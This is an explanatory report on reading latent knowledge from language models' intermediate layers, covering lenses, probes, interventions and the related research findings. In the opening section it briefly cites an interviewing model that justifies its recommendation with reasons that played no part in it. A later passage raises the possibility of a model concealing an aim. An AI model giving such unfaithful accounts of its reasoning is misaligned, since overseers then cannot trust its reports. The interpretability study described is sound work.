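# Latent knowledge in the intermediate layers of neural networks: how it is read, tested and compared with human knowledge before speech

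## How a network carries information from input to answer

Latent knowledge is information that a neural network holds internally but does not express in its output, or has not yet expressed. A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of stages called layers. Each layer computes long lists of numbers, called vectors, which anyone who runs the network can copy and study. Most of the networks studied are language models, which produce text one small piece at a time and underlie assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Interpretability is the study of what such networks learn and why they behave as they do. Since the mid-2010s, it has grown from a few tools for finding grammatical categories in a network's layers into a field in which researchers investigate whether those layers contain an answer, a detected error or a plan before it appears in the text. A similar, older question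 in developmental psychology is what infants know before they can speak.

Engineers specify how a model learns but not what it learns, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out, so researchers have to find out what a network contains. In the main phase of training, a program gives the model the start of a passage, compares its prediction with the actual continuation, and slightly adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that fix its behaviour) to make that continuation more probable. A later phase pushes the model towards answers that people rate highly. Neither phase targets truth, but *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) argues that a system's goal does not settle how the system reaches it. The paper therefore rejects some critics' conclusion that a system which only predicts sequences cannot know anything.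 Evolution selected humans for reproduction, yet humans track the truth in some domains. Researchers therefore have to investigate whether a model tracks the truth, and the model's own text may be a poor guide. The same paper gives the example of a model that interviews job candidates and then justifies its recommendation with reasons that had no part in it.

### One question, followed through the layers

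The expected continuation of the prompt "The spouse of the performer of *Imagine* is" is "Yoko Ono". One way to reach this answer is to combine two facts, that John Lennon performed the song and that Yoko Ono was his wife. Researchers call this a two-hop question, and they call Lennon, who links the two facts, the bridge entity. *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (2024) uses the singer of "Superstition", Stevie Wonder, as the bridge to his mother Lula. Such questions suit the study of latent knowledge because the bridge appears neither in the prompt nor in a correct answer, so a model that uses it does so internally.

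The model first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and replaces each with a vector of (in large models) several thousand numbers. At this stage the vector encodes little beyond the identity of its token. It then passes through the layers, and the important feature of a transformer, the design that nearly all current language models share, is that a layer adds to the vector instead of replacing it. The running vector at each text position, which every layer reads from and adds to, is the residual stream. Leaving out some rescaling steps, and writing $h_\ell$ for the residual stream after layer $\ell$, one layer does this:

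$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Attention ($\mathrm{Attn}$) moves information between positions. For each position, it computes a "query" vector and compares it with the "key" vectors at that position and all earlier ones. It converts these comparisons into weights that sum to one, then adds a weighted mix of information from those positions. The multi-layer perceptron ($\mathrm{MLP}$) works on each position separately. Barez and colleagues say that models often use it to transform features and retrieve facts. Applied across layers, the two equations show that the vector at any depth is the original token vector plus everything the layers have added so far. In this report, "activation" means such a vector at a given layer and position.

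In this scheme, information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones and from lower layers to higher ones. Because "The" comes before the song's title, its activation cannot contain anything about the song. The activation at "Imagine" can combine information about the song with the preceding words "the performer of". According to *Hopping Too Late* (2024), the early layers resolve the first hop at "Imagine", where the activation comes to encode John Lennon. In the middle layers, attention carries the critical information to the last position, the word "is". Later layers resolve the second hop there, from John Lennon to Yoko Ono.

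What remains is to turn a vector into a word. The unembedding is a fixed matrix, $W_U$, with one row for every token in the vocabulary. Multiplying it by the final vector at the last position gives each token a score, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities:

$$p(\text{next token}) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_L)\big)$$

Here $L$ is the last layer and "norm" is a rescaling. "Yoko" should get a high probability and "banana" a very low one. The program picks a probable token, appends it to the prompt, and runs the model again to get "Ono". Each run produces a great deal of internal content, but only one token is added to the prompt. If the model first writes "The performer is John Lennon", the bridge entity becomes part of the input, and later positions can use it from the first layer onward. Without that written step, the model has to complete the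 whole chain in a single pass through its layers.

The evidence is less tidy than this walk-through. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) also locates the bridge entity at an earlier token, before the second hop begins. In the models studied in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025), by contrast, all the intermediate entities sit at the last token, with earlier hops in shallower layers. A model might also skip Lennon. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024) counts it as a possible shortcut when part of the query is enough to produce the answer, and the title *Imagine* alone might suggest Yoko Ono. Or the model might encode "spouse of the performer of" as one combined relation, a possibility that *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) treats as unresolved. A model could reach the correct answer in any of these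 ways, so finding out which one it used requires looking at the activations.

### Directions, and what it means to change one

Usually, no single one of the several thousand numbers in an activation vector represents "John Lennon". A single unit often responds to several unrelated concepts, perhaps because the model packs more concepts into the vector than the vector has dimensions. Researchers therefore look for directions, which are lines in the space of possible activations that they take to represent one concept each. If $\phi$ is a vector of length one along such a line, the projection $\phi^\top h$ (the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two vectors) measures how strongly the concept is present in the activation $h$.

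Suppose an activation has two numbers instead of thousands, $h = (3, 1)$, and the direction is $\phi = (0.6, 0.8)$. The projection is $3 \times 0.6 + 1 \times 0.8 = 2.6$. A researcher can stop the run at this layer, edit the vector and let the remaining layers continue from the edited version. Adding $2\phi$ gives $(4.2, 2.6)$ and raises the projection to 4.6, which means more of the concept. Subtracting $2.6\phi$ gives $(1.44, -1.08)$ and reduces the projection to zero, which removes the concept as far as this direction captures it. Neither edit changes the part of $h$ at right angles to $\phi$.

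An intervention is any such change to an activation during a run, made to see how the output changes. Steering adds a direction, ablation removes content, and patching copies in an activation from another run. For example, one could run the model on the same prompt with "Superstition" as the song, copy the activation at the title into the *Imagine* run, and check whether the answer shifts towards a wife of Stevie Wonder. The choice of layer matters a good deal, because a patch at the very bottom merely swaps one song title for another and gives no evidence about how the model handles performers.

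Experimenters can read every number in a model, change exactly one thing and restart from an identical state, which brain scientists cannot do with a brain. The weak point is the assumption that concepts are directions in the model's activations. This holds well enough for simple methods to work on many concepts, but there are known exceptions, such as concepts spread over several interacting subspaces. Barez and colleagues treat the idea as a useful approximation in some settings. Even a direction that steers the output may be only one of several structures in the model that carry the concept.

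### What "not yet expressed" can mean

A concept, such as John Lennon, may be readable in a middle layer but no longer in the last one. The model uses the final vector to predict the next token, and *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes how the last few layers shift from intermediate content to that token. Researchers can read the earlier content with methods such as lenses, which translate a middle-layer activation into scores over the model's vocabulary.

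A model can also use information many tokens after computing it. The activations at earlier tokens remain available to attention, so something the model computes at the song title "Imagine" can affect its output a hundred tokens later, when it answers a question about the singer. The text in between may show no sign of that information.

A different kind of delay can occur during training. Researchers can save copies of a model as its parameters change, and an early copy's activations may already separate cases that its answers still confuse. Each copy is, strictly speaking, a different network, so the same sentence produces different activations in each, and a direction found in one copy may not mean the same thing in the next.

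A model also encodes information that never appears in its output. For example, a model that continues a story in the past tense has to keep track of the tense, but it rarely writes the words "past tense". Lennon is another example if the answer is just "Yoko Ono", so the same item can be unexpressed in more than one way. More troubling examples would be a fact that the model's text contradicts or an aim that it conceals.

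When knowledge eventually surfaces, in a later layer, a later sentence or a later stage of training, researchers can compare the output with the earlier readout (what a method reports about the content of an activation). When it never surfaces, they have to get the right answer from another source, or build a model with known hidden content and test whether their method finds it.

### Four claims behind "this layer knows X"

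Suppose a method returns "John Lennon" at a middle layer. Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes cutting the network at that layer's activation and treating the layers below as an encoder and the layers above as a decoder. What the encoder puts into the vector is then a separate question from what the decoder does with it. "This layer knows X" can therefore be read as at least four claims, of roughly increasing strength.

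| Claim | What it asserts | Test that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Decodable | An outside reader can recover X from the activation | A lens or a trained classifier, with controls for what the reader itself contributes |
| Used | Later layers draw on the information about X to produce the output | An intervention that changes X and leaves the rest of the activation alone |
| Belief-like | The state is coherent, and it can be wrong about X | Consistency across rewordings, negations and topics, together with interventions |
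| Reportable | The model can put X into words because it is in that state | Asking the model, then altering the state to see whether the report follows |

Decoding a property from a signal may show only that the two are correlated. Baker, Lange and colleagues note in *Use and usability* (2026) that, on the loosest notion of representation, a heart rate represents excitement for just this reason. The format of the information also matters. Signals from the retina contain the identity of the object in view, but only a complicated decoder could extract it at that stage; later processing makes it explicit. Researchers therefore often restrict themselves to simple decoders, such as a probe, a small classifier that they train on activations to predict a chosen property. A probe's score depends on the classifier and its dataset as well as on the model, as *Probing Classifiers* (2021) stresses. A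 poor score does not show that the information is absent, since it may be present in another format.

A good decoding score does not show that the network uses the information. Baker and colleagues point out that a state can hold information that is relevant to the task and easy to decode but plays no part in behaviour. Only changing the state can show that the information affects behaviour. The change has to be narrow, because Harding requires the system to use the information *about X*. If an edit damages the whole activation and the answer goes wrong, this shows only that the answer depended on something in the activation.

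To count as a belief, an internal state must be able to be wrong, and correlation alone does not make error possible. Baker and colleagues illustrate this with a person wearing prism glasses that flip the image, who reaches left for an object on the right. The person's visual states carry as much information about the scene as anyone else's, but they misrepresent it. Harding imagines a language model that classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical because it represents "waltzes" as a verb. That explanation makes sense only if an internal state can misrepresent a word and cause errors in later layers that use it in the usual way.

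Philosophers disagree about whether the definition of representation should include the possibility of error. *Representation in large language models* (2025) leaves it out of the criteria, on the ground that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing by themselves. Error is harder to leave out of a definition of belief. *Are language models rational?* (2024) argues that truth is the standard of correctness for belief, so a false belief is defective even when it benefits its owner, whereas imagining something false is not a defect. Because language models write a lot of fiction, a readout of "the castle is on fire" may reflect only the story in progress, and distinguishing that from belief takes more than one sentence on one topic. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore ask for accuracy, coherence, use, and uniformity across subjects, each of which a state can satisfy to some degree.

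A model can often infer from the conversation alone what a system like it would be doing, so an accurate report of its internal state is weak evidence that it has access to that state. The evidence is stronger if researchers change the state without changing the text and the report changes too. Comparison with a second model given only the transcript also helps, because it tests whether the text alone is enough to produce the report. Barez and colleagues conclude from the results so far that models have this kind of access for certain tasks under favourable conditions, but that it is neither universal nor reliable.

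The four claims also do not form a strict sequence in which each implies the ones before it. A model can use the tense of a passage without naming it, and it can report a thought of an elephant, on request, without believing anything about elephants. Evidence of reportability therefore cannot replace evidence of belief, even though reportability comes lower in the table.

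## Reading middle layers with the model's own output vocabulary

A transformer normally turns only its last activation into words. But the activations in every layer have the same length, so the unembedding can score tokens from any of them. In 2020 the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist tried this on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and described the results in *interpreting GPT*. The method is the logit lens (a logit is a token's score before softmax), and it treats a middle layer as if it were the last:

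$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell)\big)$$

In effect, the lens sets the later layers' additions to zero.

A hypothetical example uses a vocabulary of three tokens and an activation of three numbers, and leaves out the rescaling. On the question about the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*, the activation at the last position is $(1, 2, 3)$ in a middle layer and $(3, 1, 0)$ in the last layer.

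| Token | Row of $W_U$ | Middle-layer score | Middle-layer probability | Last-layer score | Last-layer probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yoko | (2, 0, 0) | 2 | 12% | 6 | 98% |
| John | (0, 2, 0) | 4 | 88% | 2 | 2% |
| banana | (−1, −1, 0) | −3 | 0.1% | −4 | under 0.1% |

The lens returns "John" in the middle layer, before the later layers add $(2, -1, -3)$. The third number in the activation doesn't affect the scores, because every token's row has a zero in that place. A later layer could still use it, perhaps as a marker that the question is about a spouse.

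nostalgebraist worked with a version of GPT-2 that has 48 layers and 1,600 numbers per activation, and ran it on the abstract of the paper that introduced GPT-3. In the earliest layers the top token was often nonsense. Further up came words of roughly the right kind, then better guesses. After "model with 175", for example, the lens gave "million" in some of the middle layers, while the model's final choice was a comma (the text has "billion"). The token that the model would finally prefer was usually near the top of the list by the middle layers. There were exceptions. In a passage that repeats the phrase "when people say plasma", the second "plasma" appeared only in the very last layers, although the repetition is plain to any reader.

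This method's success is a little surprising, because a model could rotate its activations at every layer and still perform the same computation. The unembedding would then produce gibberish at every layer except the last. According to nostalgebraist, the method works because the additive residual stream keeps the coordinates much the same from layer to layer, and because training penalises large weights, which favours many small changes. Some models depart from this tendency.

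### Correcting for changes of coordinates

In more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M, two openly available models, the logit lens's top token is often just the input token. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, also measured how far the lens systematically favours some tokens over others compared with the model's final output. The discrepancy was 4 to 5 bits in most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B. By the same measure, the final outputs of the smallest and largest Pythia models they compared (160 million and 12 billion parameters) differ by 0.0068 bits.

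One cause is that the same content can have different coordinates in different layers. If an earlier layer in the toy model stored its content with the first two numbers swapped, as $(2, 1, 3)$, the logit lens would return "Yoko" at 88% where it should return "John". Belrose and colleagues therefore insert a learned map for each layer, which they call a translator:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

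The matrix $A_\ell$ can rotate and stretch the activation, and the vector $b_\ell$ shifts it. Training leaves the model itself untouched and chooses $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_L(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell)\big)\Big]$$

Here $p_L$ is the model's own final distribution over the next token, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_v p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$ measures how far the lens's distribution $q$ is from it, with zero meaning that the two agree. Training fits the map to whatever the model will output, right or wrong, so it doesn't reward the map for learning facts that the model lacks.

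The tuned lens had much less bias than the logit lens and predicted the next token better on models of up to 20 billion parameters. Belrose and colleagues also checked whether the tuned lens relies on the same information as the model. They found the directions whose removal most changed the lens's output, then removed each one from the model's activations at layer 18 of Pythia 410M. Directions that had larger effects on the lens's output also tended to have larger effects on the model's output, with a rank correlation of 0.89.

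That result still leaves open whether the token the lens returns is something the layer already holds. *Tuned Lens*, the documentation for the software, describes the readout as the best prediction that can be made from a layer's activations, which is a different thing from the layer's present content. Suppose that every training prompt for the toy lens resembled the Lennon question. The map could leave $A_\ell$ as the identity and learn $b_\ell = (2, -1, -3)$, which turns $(1, 2, 3)$ into $(3, 1, 0)$. The lens would then return "Yoko" at 98% from an activation that so far mainly encoded John Lennon. Real training text is far more varied, and a single affine map cannot stand in for all the later layers, so the distortion should normally be partial. But its direction is predictable: it favours the eventual answer over intermediate steps, and the intermediate steps are often what a researcher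 wants to find. (The Jacobian lens, a later method, corrects for changes of coordinates by averaging the effects that activations have on later output, without training a map to match that output.)

### Correct in the middle, wrong at the end

The logit lens gave an early example of a model whose middle layers yield a better answer than its final output. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) gave eleven models prompts containing up to 40 worked examples of a classification task, followed by a new item to classify. In the misleading version, they swapped the labels consistently, so that every positive review, for example, was labelled "Negative". They ran 1,000 prompts per model on each of 14 datasets, including ones on sentiment, hate speech and news topics.

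In the early layers, accuracy was about the same with true and false examples. It then diverged sharply, in GPT-J between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets. From there on, accuracy with false examples fell, which Halawi and colleagues call overthinking. They measured the size of this effect by removing the contribution of the later layers, which is the same as applying the logit lens at an intermediate layer. The figures are average percentages correct, adjusted for each model's general preference for particular labels.

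| Model | False examples, full model | False examples, later layers removed | True examples, full model | True examples, later layers removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 37.4 | 47.7 | 65.5 | 64.0 |
| GPT2-XL | 42.0 | 44.6 | 54.2 | 53.7 |
| GPT-NeoX | 45.2 | 46.1 | 61.7 | 62.2 |

Each figure has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so only GPT-J's gain is large. But in all eleven models at least one earlier layer beat the full model, and in Llama-2-7B the readout at layer 19 did so on all 14 datasets.

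The cause lies largely in attention. In GPT-J, removing only the late attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention layer) raised accuracy to 47.6%, while removing only the late multi-layer perceptrons left it at 38.0%. Halawi and colleagues then used a toy dataset of plants, sports and animals to pick five heads that attend to the labels of earlier examples from the same class as the new item. Removing these five heads closed an average of 38.9% of the gap between true and false examples across the 14 real datasets, while removing five random heads did little.

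Halawi and colleagues conjecture that the model knows the right answer but gives the wrong one because it imitates the prompt. The results also fit a more modest reading, in which the model has not yet copied from the examples by the middle layers, so the readout there resembles what it would have answered without them. The prompt sets up its own labelling scheme, and following it is a reasonable way to continue the text. But the early readouts also depend on the ordinary meaning of the labels. When the researchers replaced "Positive" and "Negative" with "A" and "B" in a film-review dataset, these readouts no longer beat chance.

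Belrose and colleagues repeated the experiment with the tuned lens on BLOOM and two GPT-Neo models, for which the logit lens is unusable. On a dataset of sentence pairs, accuracy with false examples again peaked in an earlier layer and fell to chance by the last layer. The tuned lens is trained to match the model's final output, which was less accurate here, so the distortion described above cannot easily explain why earlier layers did better.

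More recent work uses the whole sequence of readouts to predict errors. In *LLM Microscope*, Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to predict whether six models had answered trivia questions correctly, using features such as the rank of the output token at each layer. Classifiers using the logit lens were right 73% to 78% of the time, compared with 57% to 74% for always guessing the more common outcome. On the three Llama models where they also tried the tuned lens, it did no better. For Llama 3 8B, asking the model how confident it was in its answer worked about as well (79%, against 78%).

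### English on the way to other languages

Meta's Llama-2 can translate French into Chinese, although its training data was about 90% English and 0.13% Chinese. In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) used the logit lens to test whether English plays a part in the model's intermediate layers even when English is neither the source nor the target language. A typical prompt had four French words with their Chinese translations, then the French word "fleur", so that the obvious next token was "花" (flower). They chose 139 Chinese words that are single tokens and have single-token English equivalents, so they could compare the probabilities of the two versions directly at each layer.

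When the largest model, which has 80 layers, translated into Chinese, the readout probabilities were close to uniform over the vocabulary up to layer 40. The English word dominated from layer 41 to layer 70, and the Chinese word dominated in the last ten layers. The sequence was similar in the smaller models, and also when the model filled in a missing word in a Chinese definition. When the model only had to repeat a Chinese word, the probabilities of the Chinese and English words rose together.

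Wendler and colleagues suggest that the middle layers represent concepts, and that these concepts lie closer to English words than to Chinese ones because of the training data. They don't conclude that the model translates into English first, because they also measured how closely the activation lines up with the rows of the unembedding. This alignment was low throughout the English phase, at around 20% on their scale, and rose to about 30% when Chinese replaced English. Much of the activation in the English phase therefore lay in directions that have little effect on token scores, like the third number in the toy example.

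Some later evidence for an English bias does not depend on the lens alone. Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, found English-like readouts for content words in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin sentences. They also found that steering worked better with directions computed from English text than with directions from the language in use. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) combines the logit lens with patching on the same prompts. When the task was to go from English to Nynorsk, a written standard of Norwegian, the probability assigned to common English function words rose from 1% at layer 16 to 47% at layer 22, then fell to 3% by layer 33. For Russian, Cyrillic characters stayed at 10% or less until layer 23 and reached 97% at layer 33. Patching showed a similar order, in which the model defaulted to English and Latin script before the target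 language. Since these prompts started from English, part of the effect may come from the source text.

The strength of the bias varies with the model. In *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026), the readouts of Qwen-3 shifted to English earlier than those of two models adapted to Japanese. The bias also varies with the method, which is a bigger problem for the original claim. In *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026) applied three methods to the same activations: the logit lens, the tuned lens, and a statistical model of where activations for each language typically lie. On exam questions in languages other than English, the logit lens put much more probability on English, while the other two favoured the languages of the task. Neither of those two methods is neutral. The tuned lens is trained to match an output that is not in English, which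 is why Wendler and colleagues had avoided it. The statistical model is fitted to activations from text in each language, which may tilt it towards the language of the prompt. As Bayazit and colleagues acknowledge, there is no ground truth to settle the disagreement.

The text used to fit a lens can change the language of its readout. He, Shen and colleagues (*Sparse Readout Prism*, 2026) fitted one Jacobian lens on English text and another on Chinese text for the model Ministral-3-8B. At one layer the two lenses disagreed on the top token for every prompt, whereas lenses fitted on different samples of the same language disagreed on at most 10% of prompts. Yet at one layer the same component of the unembedding contributed most to both lenses' top tokens on up to 78% of prompts. This fits the idea that the model uses concepts shared across languages better than the idea that it translates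 literally into English. An English token in a readout is therefore weak evidence about the language the model computes in.

### What a list of tokens leaves out

Both lenses can only return entries in the vocabulary, and many words have no entry of their own. A readout of "John" could refer to John Lennon or any other John. This limit also complicates the English result. In the experiment by Wendler and colleagues, all the Chinese words were single tokens, but only 55% of the French, 43% of the German and 13% of the Russian words were. They note that the detour through English seems weaker for languages with their own tokens, so part of it may reflect how the vocabulary splits words.

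A single token can also have several senses, which the logit lens does not separate. After "The programmer reproduced the crash and filed a", the logit lens on Qwen3.5-2B scores "bug" far above "insect", but the software and insect senses of "bug" share one row of the unembedding. To tell such senses apart, He and colleagues had to break the rows down into smaller components. With eight components per sense, they identified the intended sense in new contexts with about 90% balanced accuracy.

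Other content may have no natural token at all, such as the information that attention uses to find earlier words or the partial results of a calculation. Wendler and colleagues point out that such content appears in the logit lens only as noise. A probe can look for it, because the researcher chooses the property. Halawi and colleagues warn that a high probe score is often easy to get, since an activation has so many dimensions in which a classifier can find a pattern. When the logit lens finds the correct answer, the information at least lies along a direction that the model's output step uses, although later layers may still overwrite it before the model answers.

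## Training a probe and judging its score

A probe scores an activation much as a lens does, but the researcher fits the probe's rows of numbers to labelled examples instead of taking them from the unembedding. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, were among the first to use probes on middle layers, in networks that recognise images. They compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in the network at once. The comparison is flawed because a probe, unlike a thermometer, has to learn its task, and much of the later argument about probes concerns this difference.

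### The procedure

*Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) tested whether the middle layers of three openly available models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, separate favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones. The steps are much the same for any other property.

1. Choose a property that has a definite answer for each example. Here it is whether the review is positive.
2. Collect examples and label them, with about as many positive as negative ones.
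3. Run the model on each review and save the activation at one layer and one position. The last token is a common choice, because only there can the activation draw on the whole text.
4. Fit a classifier that predicts the label from the saved activations. The model's own parameters stay fixed.
5. Measure the classifier's accuracy on reviews that played no part in the fitting.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for every layer, with a new classifier each time.

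The usual classifier is logistic regression:

$$p(y=1 \mid h_\ell) = \sigma(w^\top h_\ell + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $y=1$ means that the review is positive, $w$ is a vector with one weight for each number in the activation, and $b$ shifts the threshold. Fitting chooses $w$ and $b$ to minimise

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(y_i \mid h_{\ell,i}) + \lambda \lVert w\rVert^2$$

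The first term is large when the classifier gives the correct labels a low probability, and the second penalizes large weights. For the earlier activation $(3, 1)$, the weights $(0.6, 0.8)$ and $b=-2$ give a score of 0.6 and a probability of 65%. The probe scores each review by projecting its activation onto the direction given by the weight vector. With more than two classes, the formula becomes $\mathrm{softmax}(Wh_\ell + b)$, which is similar to the logit lens with a learned matrix in place of the unembedding.

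Step 5 matters because a linear classifier with $d$ weights and a threshold can separate almost any set of $d+1$ points, however they are labeled. If an activation has 4,000 numbers and the training set has 4,000 reviews, a probe can therefore score 100% on the training set even if coin tosses decided the labels. Choosing the best layer by its test score can also inflate that score, though usually less, and choosing it on a separate validation set avoids this.

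In the film-review test, accuracy at the prompt was 75.1% in the third block of layers and about 90% in the middle, three-quarter and final blocks. Accuracy also varied with position in the text. For Llama-3.1-8B, the average over four layers fell from 87.4% at the prompt to 75.4% at the twentieth token of the model's continuation. Adding hidden layers to the probe didn't improve accuracy, which suggests that for this property a single direction captures most of what such probes can find.

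### Which layers come out best

Alain and Bengio probed ResNet-50, an image classifier, for the categories it had learned to assign. The probes' error rate fell at almost every step, from 94% after the first of the network's 16 main blocks to 77% after the eighth and 31% after the last. It fell because training pushes the last layer to make exactly these categories separable by a linear classifier.

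A language model's last layer is used to predict the next token, and an earlier layer is often better for other purposes. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) used the activations of each layer as summaries of texts in 32 tasks that involve classifying, clustering or ranking them. They tested several kinds of language model, including Pythia, Llama 3, BERT (which uses the words on both sides of a gap to fill it) and Mamba (which is not a transformer). In nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the last one, by 2% to 16% on average, and the best layer was often near the middle.

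Skean and colleagues attribute the pattern to autoregressive training, in which a model predicts each item from the ones before it. In Pythia, the activations of a text's tokens become more alike in the middle layers, which they interpret as compression that discards noise. Among image models, AIM, which predicts patches of an image in order, also peaked in the middle, while four vision transformers with other training objectives kept improving up to the last layer. But autoregressive training can't be the whole explanation, because BERT's intermediate layers also did better than its last, even though BERT is not autoregressive and shows little of this compression.

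Those tasks measure how useful a layer is in general, but a particular property may be easiest to read from a different layer. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, probed every layer of 25 models for a word's dictionary form ("walk" for "walked") and its inflection (past tense). Linear probes recovered the dictionary form best in the earliest layers. In DeBERTa-v3-Large, accuracy then fell from about 0.9 to 0.3 in later layers. Accuracy on inflection stayed between 0.9 and 1.0 at all depths in most of the languages tested. The middle layers are therefore a sensible place to start, but a researcher still has to probe the rest.

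### Why "the information is present" says little

It is tempting to report a successful probe by saying that the layer contains information about the label. In the technical sense of information, that was never in doubt. Mutual information, $I(Y;X)$, is the number of bits of uncertainty about a label $Y$ that disappear once $X$ is known. Since a layer computes its output from its input by a fixed rule, anything that can be worked out from the activation can also be worked out from the text, by computing the activation first. This is the data processing inequality:

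$$I(Y; h_\ell) \le I(Y; x)$$

where $x$ is the text.

The inequality also often holds in the other direction. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) assumes that no two sentences produce the same activations. Someone with unlimited computing power could then recover the sentence from the activations, so the activations hold exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) argues that language models do produce different activations for different prompts.

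This poses a problem for identifying latent knowledge. The prompt "The spouse of the performer of *Imagine* is" already has full information about the answer in this sense, because only one answer fits. A model that had never encountered Lennon in training would also carry that information, as long as its activations kept this prompt distinct from others. However, the answer can be harder to extract from some layers than from others.

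Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, therefore define information relative to a limited class of readers, $\mathcal{V}$, such as all logistic regressions:

$$I_{\mathcal V}(X\to Y)=H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid\varnothing)-H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X)$$

$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X)=\inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\mathbb E\big[-\log_2 f[x](y)\big]$$

The second line is the average surprise, in bits, at the correct label for the best reader in the class. The first line subtracts this from the same average for the best reader that is given no input ($\varnothing$). If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible reader, the result is ordinary mutual information.

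Suppose an activation consists of two numbers. The first is $+1$ if the review contains "good" and $-1$ if it contains "bad". The second is $-1$ if "not" comes before that word and $+1$ otherwise. All four combinations are equally common.

| Phrase | Activation | Label | Product of the two numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | (1, 1) | positive | 1 |
| not good | (1, −1) | negative | −1 |
| bad | (−1, 1) | negative | −1 |
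| not bad | (−1, −1) | positive | 1 |

The activation determines the label, so the mutual information between them is one bit. But the best logistic regression gives each label a probability of 50% for every phrase, because neither number on its own favours either label. The usable information for linear readers is therefore zero. If the next layer multiplies the two numbers, a linear reader can recover the label perfectly, and the usable information rises to one bit while the mutual information does not change. Xu and colleagues stress that computation can create usable information, and give decrypting a message as an example.

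On this view, researchers who report a probing result have to say what is reading the information. For a claim about the model, the most important reader is the rest of the network, which isn't limited to logistic regression. Later layers could combine the two numbers in the table even though a linear probe fails on them.

### Selectivity and the case for powerful probes

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) gave the main reason to doubt that a stronger probe is always better. Hewitt and Liang trained probes to predict the part of speech of each word in newspaper text, choosing among 45 tags, from the activations of ELMo, a language model from before transformers became standard. A powerful enough probe could identify each word and memorise its usual tag, and its score would then reflect the probe's own capacity to learn.

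To measure this capacity, they built a control task. It gives every word in the vocabulary a random tag and keeps that tag wherever the word occurs, so that "love" might always count as a preposition. The activations cannot encode these arbitrary tags, since nothing in ELMo's training depended on them, and the probe has to memorise them word by word. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. For a linear probe on ELMo's first layer:

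$$97.2 - 71.2 = 26.0$$

For a probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units:

$$97.3 - 92.8 = 4.5$$

The larger probe scores 0.1 points higher on parts of speech and 21.6 points higher on the nonsense task. Its part-of-speech score is therefore much weaker evidence about ELMo, even though it is slightly higher. The table adds three other conditions. The control accuracies in its last two rows were calculated by subtraction from the published figures.

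| Activations | Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo, first layer | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, first layer | 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| ELMo, first layer | 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| ELMo, second layer | Linear | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| Untrained network | Linear | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |

Shrinking the probe's hidden layer to ten units reduces accuracy on the real task by almost nothing, so most of the larger probe's capacity was unnecessary. Hewitt and Liang suggest that a probe's results depend on its own ability to learn the task as well as on the representation it is trained on.

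Pimentel and colleagues reject the distinction between a probe that finds structure and one that learns the task. Their argument starts from the fact that any probe $q$ gives a lower bound on mutual information:

$$I(Y; h_\ell) \ge H(Y) - H_q(Y \mid h_\ell)$$

Here $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the label beforehand, and $H_q$ is the probe's average surprise at the correct label. A better probe tightens the bound, so a researcher who wants to know how much information the representation contains should use the best probe available, however complex. They also ask why memorisation should count against a probe, when learning a language involves memorising many words.

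The argument is valid, but its conclusion already follows from the data processing inequality. Pimentel and colleagues themselves conclude that a perfect probe would give insight into language but none into the model, and they recommend that future work define ease of extraction more rigorously. They also measured how much information multilingual BERT adds to fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every context. For parts of speech, the estimate was higher with BERT than with fastText in only five of eleven languages, and in Turkish it was 4.2% lower. In theory, BERT's activations cannot hold less information than the word alone. The lower estimates come from probes trained on limited data, so even these experiments partly measure how easy the information is to extract.

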